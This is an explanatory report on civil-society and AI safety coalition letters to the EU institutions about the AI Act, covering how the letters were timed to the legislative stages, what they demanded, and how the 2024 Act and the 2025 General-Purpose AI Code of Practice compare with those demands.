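# Civil-society coalition letters to the EU institutions on the AI Act

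## What is a sign-on letter, and how does it reach the EU institutions?

A sign-on letter is a public letter that a few organisations, called the drafting group, write and then invite others to sign. The drafting group settles the text and its demands before the others sign. Campaigners usually send the letter to people who are about to make a decision, and publish it at the same time so that journalists and other officials see it too. Between 2023 and 2025, coalitions of digital-rights, human-rights and AI safety organisations sent the EU institutions a series of these letters about the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

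### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates uses of AI according to their risk and bans some of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists nine banned practices on its *AI Act* page, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, added the ninth, which covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That ban takes effect in December 2026.

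Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in a listed sensitive area such as hiring, exam scoring or credit. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can be used for many tasks. The most capable of these are subject to extra rules because they pose large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic risks.

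The Act also divides duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that sells a welfare risk-scoring system to several municipalities. The company is the provider and each municipality is a deployer. Much of what rights groups wrote to Brussels concerns this division. In *Civil society statement*, Aszódi (2023) complained on behalf of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch that the Commission's draft dealt with transparency while a system is being developed but not once it is in use.

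### Who can change the text at each stage

Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, so a letter sent before there is a proposal should go to the Commission officials drafting it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, wrote open letters at this stage. EDRi's own account, *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses*, reports that the Commission sent detailed answers and that 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote in support.

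The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The power to amend it then passed to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, the co-legislators, which must both adopt the same text. The Council consists of the member states' governments. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a working party of national experts examines a proposal's technical points, and the member states' ambassadors handle the politically sensitive ones. A coalition that wants to move the Council therefore has to write to national governments as well as to Brussels. In Parliament, committees prepare the position, and one member, the rapporteur, leads the work on the file.

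A letter to MEPs does best to arrive before the committee votes, because the full Parliament is unlikely to overturn the committee's negotiating mandate. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that committees adopted 187 negotiating mandates at first reading between 2019 and 2024. Members challenged 20 of them before the full Parliament, and every challenge failed. The rights coalition wrote before the committee vote in 2023, publishing a letter to MEPs on 19 April, about three weeks before the two lead committees were due to vote on 11 May.

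Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they negotiate in trilogue, the closed talks in which the two institutions and the Commission agree the final text. The rapporteur leads for Parliament, with a committee chair or vice-chair presiding and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups attending. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency leads for the governments. They work from a document with a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. By Del Monte's figures, 297 of the 415 files that Parliament and the Council concluded between 2019 and 2024 went through trilogue, and 86% of proposals passed at first reading, so there is seldom a later round to amend the text.

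Outsiders see little of the trilogue talks. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing their content, and the EU's judges have criticised the absence of detailed and uniform minutes. A letter sent during trilogue has to target a handful of people, some of whom may already be sympathetic. In *EU: Civil society organisations urge European Parliament to stand strong*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) credits one such letter to Access Now, EDRi and ten other groups. It went to the AI Act's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, shortly before the session of 24 October 2023. Parliament had already put several of the coalition's protections into its position, and the groups needed its negotiators not to trade them away.

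After a provisional deal, the text is hard to change. MEPs may still table amendments, but Del Monte warns that adopting any would send the negotiators back to the Council. In practice, a letter at this point can ask legislators to approve or reject the text. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, asked the member states and Parliament to approve it in *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024).

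After the AI Act was adopted, drafting moved to the guidelines, templates, technical standards and codes to which the Act leaves a great deal. The Commission oversees these through its AI Office, which supports and enforces the Act. Iwańska and colleagues, writing for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describe the bodies around the Office: a Board of member-state representatives, a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum with seats for industry and civil society. National authorities do much of the enforcement.

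Independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that tells providers of general-purpose models how to comply, and took comments from interested parties, as the Commission explained in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Coalitions still tended to write to the Commission's political leadership. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, acknowledged the chairs' efforts but was addressed to Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. A narrower complaint went to a less senior figure, the head of the AI Office. ECNL coordinated that letter when the Advisory Forum was slow to appear after a call for members had closed in September 2025, and the civil-liberties group Statewatch published it as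 *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

Amending the Act restarts the legislative process. The Commission makes a new proposal, and coalitions have to persuade both the Parliament and the Council again. This happened with the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025.

### Two families of signatories

EDRi coordinates the larger and older coalition. Its members described themselves in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* as "digital, human rights and social justice groups". They mainly want outright bans on the uses of AI they consider incompatible with fundamental rights, above all biometric surveillance in public, predictive policing and profiling of migrants. For uses that remain legal, they want public registers, rights impact assessments before deployment, and a way for affected people to complain.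 They cite harms that are already happening, mostly to people already at a disadvantage: migrants, racialised communities and people who depend on welfare.

The second family consists of AI safety organisations, whose main concern is the harm very capable models might do through accident or misuse. It includes The Future Society; Pour Demain, a think-tank that develops EU policy on general-purpose AI; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which says on its AI Act website that it works to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks" from technology. There are fewer of these groups, and they work more closely on the technical detail. Jimmy Farrell, Pour Demain's EU AI policy co-lead, worked on the Act in the secretariat of Parliament's internal market committee before joining the think-tank (Tech Policy Press, *Jimmy Farrell*). The safety groups mainly want firm obligations on the companies that build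 the largest models, with outside checks. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) asked for independent bodies to assess general-purpose systems, since companies could not be trusted "to self-police", and for a new EU agency to coordinate enforcement.

The two families' priorities overlap more than their vocabulary does. In July 2023, both objected to rules that would let a company decide its own legal status. Brakel and Uuk wanted to stop providers of general-purpose systems from escaping regulation by declaring that nobody should use their product for high-risk purposes. The EDRi coalition opposed a clause that would let developers judge whether their own systems were risky enough to count as high-risk.

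Relations are nevertheless wary, at least on one side. Iwańska and colleagues criticised organisations with "longtermist" views, which give great weight to humanity's distant future, for drawing policymakers away from "existing, real-life harms". They also recommended defining civil society in a way that would exclude these organisations from its seats on the Advisory Forum. Relations were less wary in 2021, when FLI signed the rights coalition's founding statement.

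### How the July 2023 statement came together

The coalition's founding statement, published on 30 November 2021, set the pattern for later letters. It called for nine changes to the Commission's proposal, and EDRi announced it in *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Ten organisations drafted it, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum and PICUM, a platform for the rights of undocumented migrants. They addressed it to the Council, Parliament and every member-state government. These were the right recipients because the Council and Parliament had yet to amend the proposal.

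The number of signatories changed over time because the drafting group kept the statement open after the launch. Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* mentions 114 organisations. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* has a numbered list of 115. EDRi's announcement refers to EDRi "and 119" others, but the list beneath it now has 124 lines. Nine names on EDRi's list, including Human Rights Watch, are missing from AlgorithmWatch's. The coalition gave the number as 123 when it cited the statement in its April 2023 letter, which the European Disability Forum published.

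Thirteen organisations drafted the coalition's statement of 12 July 2023 for the trilogue that began that summer. Eight of them had helped draft the 2021 statement. The new statement repeated many demands from the April letter to MEPs almost word for word and added others suited to trilogue. *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, the version on Access Now's website, asked negotiators to reject the Council's exemption for national security, remove the loopholes the Council had introduced for police and border authorities, and restore the Commission's original method of deciding which systems are high-risk. These requests suit a four-column document because a negotiator can grant them by choosing the text in one column over the text in another.

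EDRi and ECNL both announced 150 signatories, ECNL under the heading *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people's rights* (2023). Statewatch, in *EU: Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*, claimed "more than 150". Its numbered list has exactly 150 entries, made up of the 13 drafters and 137 others, but some are duplicates. ECNL appears as both a drafter and a signatory. D64, a German digital-policy association, is listed on two consecutive lines that differ only in a capital letter and a legal suffix. "Data Privacy Brasil" and "Data Privacy Brasil Research Association" are probably the same body. One entry, "Anna Henga", looks like a person's name. The list therefore has 147 or 148 distinct names, so "more than 150" is too high, though "about 150" would be fair.

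Who signed is more informative than how many signed. Specialist digital-rights groups, such as Homo Digitalis in Greece and epicenter.works in Austria, are a minority. The others include refugee and migrant associations, anti-racism networks, Roma organisations, sex workers' alliances, the European federation of homelessness services, Catholic justice-and-peace commissions and Transparency International. Some signatories are from as far away as Paraguay, Nepal, Liberia and Canada. FLI, The Future Society and Pour Demain did not sign.

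A list like this is meant to show officials that the demands have support beyond a few technology specialists, including from people who work with those affected by AI systems. EDRi had sought this broader support since before the 2021 proposal, holding workshops with affected groups and recruiting beyond the organisations that usually follow digital policy. The European AI Fund, which finances many of these organisations, noted in a summary of its grantees' reports that trust between partners was strong but that it remained hard to draw in groups with different interests and levels of expertise.

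Signing also commits an organisation to little. A signature shows that the organisation agrees with the text, but not whether anyone there would spend a day defending it. A footnote in the 2021 statement described its contents as a "baseline agreement" and noted that some signatories held more specific and more extensive positions. A text that 120 organisations can sign is bound to be a minimum of this kind. Political scientists have tried to measure whether officials respond to the number of signatories, their variety or neither.

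### The tools used beside the letter

Letters are the visible part of a campaign that runs mostly through other channels. The most precise of these is the proposed amendment, in which an organisation writes the legal wording it wants. Brakel and Uuk, for example, drafted a new clause 28b.5, with a justification, that would require providers of general-purpose systems to run "know your customer" checks. ECNL published its amendments in successive sets, one on the national security exclusion and another on risk designation and impact assessments. The April 2023 letter to MEPs linked to the coalition's proposed amendments so that an assistant persuaded by the letter could find wording for the MEP to table.

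Civil-society groups use meetings to explain, bargain and find out what is still undecided. A letter can support these talks when they stall. ECNL, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties were already talking to the Commission about the Advisory Forum in 2024 when Iwańska and colleagues suggested that open letters and media coverage "might be necessary" to add public pressure.

A consultation reply, unlike a letter, is invited, and it goes to the people doing the drafting. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had been contributing to the Code of Practice since September 2024, commented on the third draft during the consultation window of 11 to 30 March 2025. BEUC described this in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) and thanked the chairs for holding a workshop with civil society.

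Unlike sign-on letters, which organisations sign, petitions are signed by individual citizens. According to EDRi, Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance, had the support of eighty organisations and a quarter of a million people by June 2023. The campaign was a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition that the Commission has to register before organisers can collect signatures. EDRi says registration forced the Commission to publicly acknowledge that the EU had the power to act on the subject.

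Coalitions also use the press to reach people who will never read a consultation file. EDRi counted 25 mentions of itself in the first round of coverage of the 2021 proposal, in outlets including Politico and the Financial Times. A long list of signatories gives reporters a headline. The trade magazine Computer Weekly titled its report on the November 2021 statement *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act*.

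## What did the 2023 letters ask for, and what did the AI Act contain?

The rights coalition published at least seven joint letters and statements between July 2023 and the end of the trilogue that December. In the first, the signatories asked for changes across the whole Act, but by the last one they were mainly asking negotiators to keep the limits on police AI that Parliament had already adopted.

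### How the demands narrowed

The coalition addressed its statement of 12 July, which had about 150 signatories, to Parliament, the Council and the Commission (EDRi, *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights*, 2023). The full text on Access Now's website contains eighteen demands. Eight would help people find out when an AI system affects them and challenge the result. Another eight would limit surveillance by police, border and security agencies. The last two, on industry, were to set clear duties for providers of general-purpose AI and to remove the clause letting developers judge their own systems' risk. That clause became the Article 6(3) exemption.

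In September the campaign switched to separate letters on different subjects. The letter of 7 September dealt only with the exemption. EDRi and Access Now wrote it with the consumer organisation BEUC, and EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023) reports more than 115 signatories. The signatories included Norwegian, Swedish and Spanish consumer associations and Swedish pensioners' organisations, none of which had signed in July.

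The exemption was hard to remove because Parliament and the Council each wanted a version of it. The Commission's draft had treated every system with a listed use as high-risk, which the coalition preferred, but the Commission does not vote on the final text. Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* describes the two alternatives in a footnote. The Council would exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would count a system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk". A developer who thought its system did not would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond. Parliament's amendments, published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), also provided for fines if a company misclassified its system and started selling it before the three months were up.

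A statement of 19 September on police, migration and national security had 115 signatories, some of them individual academics. The annex to Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023) recommends which institution's wording negotiators should choose on most points, for example Parliament's ban on predictive policing over the Council's national security exemption. It also notes where Parliament had stopped short of the coalition's demands. Parliament's ban on emotion recognition covered only certain sectors, and a ban on automated behaviour detection had strong support in the full Parliament but was not included in the text.

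On 28 September more than sixty organisations wrote to the co-legislators, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*. Their main demand was a fundamental rights impact assessment for every high-risk system, as in Parliament's draft Article 29a, with public findings. The letter's text, in Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023), connects this demand to the Article 6 dispute. If a provider could exempt its own system, its users' duties would disappear too, and a public authority could deploy it without an assessment. That month, over 100 academics also asked negotiators to keep Parliament's version of the assessments, in the Brussels Privacy Hub's *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment* (2023).

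On 23 October, twelve groups wrote to Parliament's two rapporteurs. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), they urged the MEPs to "defend the Parliament mandate", above all its bans and impact assessments, and made no new demands. They warned that a deal made at the expense of these protections would waste two and a half years of work.

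On 29 November the coalition wrote to the national governments in the Council. EDRi's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) lists sixteen signatories, though the copy on Access Now's website lists fifteen. The coalition asked for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces), no arbitrary exemptions for police, migration or national security, and public accountability for the riskiest systems. Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) also warns that partial bans would probably "legitimise rather than limit" the worst forms of surveillance.

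The last letter went out on 8 December, during the final negotiating session. Seventy organisations and 34 individuals signed it, including Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They addressed all three institutions, according to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) is almost entirely about police and migration authorities, and does not mention impact assessments, complaint rights or the Article 6 exemption.

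The letter may have come too late even for that. The session opened on 6 December. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes an official who was present as saying that negotiators got to the bans only at 6am, after a night of talks. That was probably the morning of 7 December. The institutions reached their deal on 9 December, according to European Sources Online's chronology.

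### The July demands and the final text

The coalition published its assessment of the Act on 3 April 2024, based on a draft dated 6 March. The table below compares eight of the main July demands with the adopted Regulation. It also shows what Parliament had voted for on 14 June 2023, four weeks before the July statement. The vote was 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

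| July 2023 demand | Parliament, June 2023 | The Act, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published impact assessment by every deployer of a high-risk system, with civil society involved | Yes, for high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance; involving outsiders is optional | Partly met |
| Public registration of all high-risk uses, including by police | Yes, for public authorities | Public authorities register their use; police and migration entries are secret | Partly met |
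| Rights to complain, to representation and to a remedy | Rights to complain and to an explanation | Rights to complain and to an explanation | Partly met |
| Full ban on live and retrospective facial recognition in public | Full ban on live use; retrospective use only for serious crime, with a judge's approval | Police may use live recognition for three purposes; no ban on retrospective use | Partly met |
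| Ban on all predictive policing, of people and places | Broad ban | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality | Partly met |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education only | Partly met |
| No blanket national security exemption | No such exemption | Exemption | Refused |
| No Article 6(3) exemption | Exemption, with notice to an authority | Exemption, with registration | Refused |

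The coalition got none of the eight demands in the table in full. It came closer on accessibility for people with disabilities, which is not in the table. High-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements, but the coalition wanted this for all AI systems.

The Act left large gaps in the demands it partly met. The duty in Article 27 to assess effects on rights does not apply to most private employers, so they can screen job applicants with a high-risk system without carrying out an assessment. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that deployers "could involve" affected groups and civil society. A requirement to involve them was dropped late in the negotiations, according to the coalition's review, published by Amnesty International. The coalition also objects that deployers must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs, but have no explicit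 duty to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them.

The registration rules have a similar gap. A private company must register a high-risk system it sells, but not one it only uses. Police and migration authorities register in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, as the European Commission's *Article 49* page shows.

The facial recognition result looks even weaker beside the Commission's 2021 proposal, which already banned live police use with exceptions that member states could authorise. Parliament deleted the exceptions, and the trilogue restored them. Under Article 5, police may use live recognition to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The negotiators did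 tighten the conditions. Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority and must complete an impact assessment first. In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The Commission's proposal let them request it during or after the use, with no fixed deadline.

The ban on predictive policing covers only judgements about individuals. It does not cover software that predicts which streets will see burglaries, although the July statement had specifically asked for the ban to include locations. Police may also use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

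The coalition's review is wrong or unclear on three points. It says that emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are both banned in workplaces and schools but legal for police and migration authorities, which is true only of emotion recognition. Article 5 bans biometric categorisation (sorting people by their bodily data) in any setting when the aim is to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban's exception for sorting biometric data mentions law enforcement but not migration control.

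Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to national authorities. This includes public-interest organisations, which are legal persons, although the review also criticises the Act for excluding them. The Act does lack the general right to representation that the coalition wanted for affected people.

Third, providers who use the Article 6(3) exemption must register the systems they have exempted. This duty was challenged again when the Commission reopened the Act. Under Article 49 it also covers systems for police and migration authorities, although the review says it does not. Those entries go into the closed section, so the public still cannot see them.

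The exemption is narrower than the coalition feared in September. It covers systems that do not pose a significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human decision. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. But the provider still makes the first judgement on whether its system qualifies, and the Act omits Parliament's three-month check by an authority. Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies" in an internal paper that Maggiore and colleagues obtained.

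Some of the successes the review attributes to the coalition predate the 2023 trilogue letters. The coalition wrote that it had "successfully convinced" the institutions of the need for impact assessments, but Parliament had already voted for them in June. Parliament had also voted for the bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists its restrictions on both live and retrospective facial recognition. The July statement and later letters could have helped preserve these measures but came too late to introduce them. The final text is weaker than Parliament's on all of these points, and it omits Parliament's ban on exporting prohibited systems.

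### What the governments wanted

Much of what the civil-society groups lost matches what member states asked for in private. Maggiore and colleagues, reporting for the journalism group Investigate Europe, analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of member states' ambassadors and interviewed people who took part in the negotiations.

France's main concern was national security. In November 2022 its representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A source on Parliament's side said that this was one of the toughest battles of the negotiation and that their side lost it.

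Other governments defended particular police tools. In October 2023 the ambassador of Spain, which then held the Council presidency, called predictive policing "an important tool", and a month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also argued against a complete ban. On 29 November, the day the coalition wrote to the Council, Denmark's ambassador said any ban on emotion recognition had to be proportionate. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia criticised extending bans to law enforcement.

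France also wanted to let police search for people by signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge, when they suspected violent extremism or terrorism. France and six other countries pressed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of the ban.

These minutes are good evidence of what governments wanted, and the Act moved towards their positions on most of these points. However, several states had asked for dozens more crimes than the sixteen it lists.

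Maggiore and colleagues probably overstate the effect of the national security exemption when they write that police with security concerns could now freely target protests with AI surveillance. Article 2(3) of the Act exempts the use of AI systems only when it is "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so ordinary policing stays under the Act. But the Act does not define national security, which gives governments room to stretch the term. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer whom the journalists interviewed, expected the exemptions to matter little in practice because national constitutions still protect people's rights.

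### The dispute over foundation models

The July statement demanded clear duties on general-purpose AI systems, which people usually called foundation models in the 2023 debate. The coalition's later letters did not repeat this demand. Other campaigners took up the subject in November, when it nearly stopped the negotiations.

Companies had been asking for lighter rules since the summer. In an open letter on 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives from firms including Siemens, Renault, Heineken and Airbus warned that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. They objected in particular to regulating foundation models heavily regardless of their use, and wanted the law to state broad principles instead.

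By the autumn, Parliament and the Spanish presidency favoured a tiered system in which the most powerful models would face extra duties, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before release and outside audits afterwards. France, Germany and Italy rejected this on 10 November, then published a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis attributes their position to pressure from the developers Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Bareis argues that a code without outside checks or penalties could not really be mandatory, and that the costs would fall on the smaller firms and public agencies that build on these models.

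The replies went to the governments responsible. On 26 November the AI ethics institute AI4People published a letter from its president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi to the French, Italian and German leaders, Macron, Meloni and Scholz. AI4People's accompanying statement, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), called self-regulation "ridiculous", defended Parliament's proposal and pointed out that the European Digital SME Alliance, which speaks for 45,000 businesses, wanted foundation models regulated. Davies, in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, describes what is probably the same letter, with the same date and recipients, but attributes it to Atomium, a science and democracy organisation.

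Two days later, a group of AI experts wrote to only the German government. They warned that people would regard the Act as "a historic failure" if it left out foundation models.

The Mozilla Foundation wrote to Parliament's lead negotiators instead. Its letter is undated but probably earlier, since it discusses the differences between Parliament's and the Council's texts and does not mention the three governments' paper. Mozilla wanted duties on the original developers and a broad definition of the models covered. Like FLI, it opposed letting developers avoid those duties through disclaimers against high-risk use. It also asked for proportionate treatment of open-source developers, a group that includes Mozilla.

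The presidency negotiating for the Council had backed binding rules, which gave these campaigners an advantage that the opponents of police AI lacked. The final Act contains such rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the annexes that specify these documents.

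Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including through adversarial testing. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider that breaks the rules.

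The Act was still a compromise. It does not require the outside audits in the tiered proposal, and it includes the codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, in the form of the voluntary Code of Practice. Much of the practical detail therefore had to be written after the Act became law.

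## What happened to the letters on the Code of Practice and on reopening the Act?

Much of the detail on the largest models went into the Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Civil-society groups wrote to the Commission about the Code at least three times during the drafting and got part of what they wanted. They then spent nine months opposing plans to delay and amend the Act. Legislators did both, but kept one safeguard the groups had defended.

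### Which risks the third draft made compulsory

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the Code had to specify which risks to look for. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 11 March, had two lists. Every such provider had to assess the four risks on the first: large-scale cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. The chairs put other risks in an appendix, "for potential consideration". These included risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

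Critics called the second list voluntary, which was close to the truth because each provider decided whether the list's two conditions applied. On paper, a provider had to assess a risk on the list if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

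It is less clear how much of this was new. The chairs said they had left out some risks they had earlier considered for the compulsory list because other laws dealt with them better. But the second list replaced one already called "Additional risks for consideration", so child sexual abuse material and intimate images may never have been compulsory.

### The March letter to Commissioner Virkkunen

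Sixteen organisations and individuals wrote to Executive Vice-President Virkkunen at the end of March, asking for these risks to go on the compulsory list. Their letter, on CDT's website, explains how leaving them off would weaken other parts of the Code. Outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified, so they would miss any others. The provider could also argue that it need not share information about those missed risks with the companies building on its model. Those companies would then have to find the problems themselves.

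The signatories disputed three reasons the chairs had given for the change. One was that building on the safety frameworks many AI companies already had would make compliance easy. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination.

The chairs also argued that rights risks arise more clearly in finished systems than in the underlying models, and that other laws cover them. CDT's European office had answered this on 18 March in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A system built on a powerful model may not be high-risk, in which case the Act's main requirements do not apply to it. If it is high-risk, its provider has to address only the risks that can be reduced through the system's design or by supplying technical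 information, which leaves out faults in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. CDT is persuasive here because the chairs had named these same laws as the better place for the risks they left out.

The third reason was legal, and it was stronger. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, so the chairs left out risks that less advanced models also pose. The signatories pointed out that the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and that a model can also fall under the systemic-risk rules because of its reach. CDT added evidence that some rights risks do grow with capability, citing a study in which larger models processed African-American English better than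 smaller ones but showed more prejudice against it.

To support their reading, the signatories cited a letter that eight of the Act's negotiators had sent Virkkunen on 25 March. The eight were Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs; six current and former MEPs who had been shadow rapporteurs; and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council during Spain's presidency. They said that the negotiators in the trilogue had never meant to make these assessments voluntary, and urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. They could say what they had intended when they negotiated the law, while civil-society groups could only argue about what it meant. Even so, they quoted the part of the definition that lists fundamental rights and not the part about high-impact capabilities.

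The negotiators also had better access. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that he and other former negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on the day of their letter, and that he saw "space for improvement". A spokesperson said only that the Commission reserved its position.

Rights groups, including ECNL, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, signed the March letter together with AI safety groups, including Pour Demain and The Future Society. ECNL signed even though it had earlier criticised "longtermist" organisations. The four compulsory risks already covered most of the AI safety groups' concerns, so Pour Demain and The Future Society were backing an addition that mattered more to the rights groups. EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International, which had led the 2023 campaign, did not sign.

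### The June letter from Hinton, Acemoglu and others

Companies and the US government were pressing for a weaker Code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on the companies' lobbying, and a letter from the US mission to the EU opposing the Code. The chairs had reason to listen to the companies, because a voluntary code achieves little if no one signs it. The March signatories had already worried that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

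On 25 June, when the Code was almost finished, more than forty academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. This group mainly defended the Code against companies that wanted to weaken it further, whereas the March signatories had attacked a draft. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that they called the Code proportionate and said most of its obligations would affect only five to fifteen companies. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn* quotes their complaint that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing".

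They asked for compulsory third-party testing of models with systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to release a model quickly could not distort the results. They also asked for regular reviews of the Code, with a procedure for emergency updates, and for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the wider team to 200, about the size of the team that oversees the Digital Services Act.

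CADE reports that the whole coalition also took up the March complaint about fundamental rights, but the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a signatory, presents that criticism as its own view.

### What the final Code requires

The Commission published the final text on 10 July (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The four compulsory risks are the same as in March. For all other risks, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a provider to list those that could stem from its model, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. To make the list, the provider must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

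This is firmer than the March draft, which offered the same examples for "potential consideration". A provider that did not consider discrimination would now break its commitment. The chairs also added a capability for "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk.

But a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, the condition to which the signatories had objected. A provider can therefore put discrimination on its list, conclude that discrimination does not meet this condition, and do no further testing. The March signatories had asked for a duty to assess these risks, but got only a duty to consider them.

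The June request for outside testing had a better result, partly because the March draft already contained most of it. Under the final Code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk that the provider has identified. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use this exception, the provider must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A model that is much more capable than its predecessors would struggle to qualify.
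- The provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It may then go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is more worrying, since companies had told the chairs that there were too few competent evaluators. The duty is also slightly narrower than in March, when outsiders were to carry out risk assessments that included model tests, whereas the final text mentions only the tests. Evaluators still do not have to look for risks that the provider has missed, a gap the March signatories had warned about.

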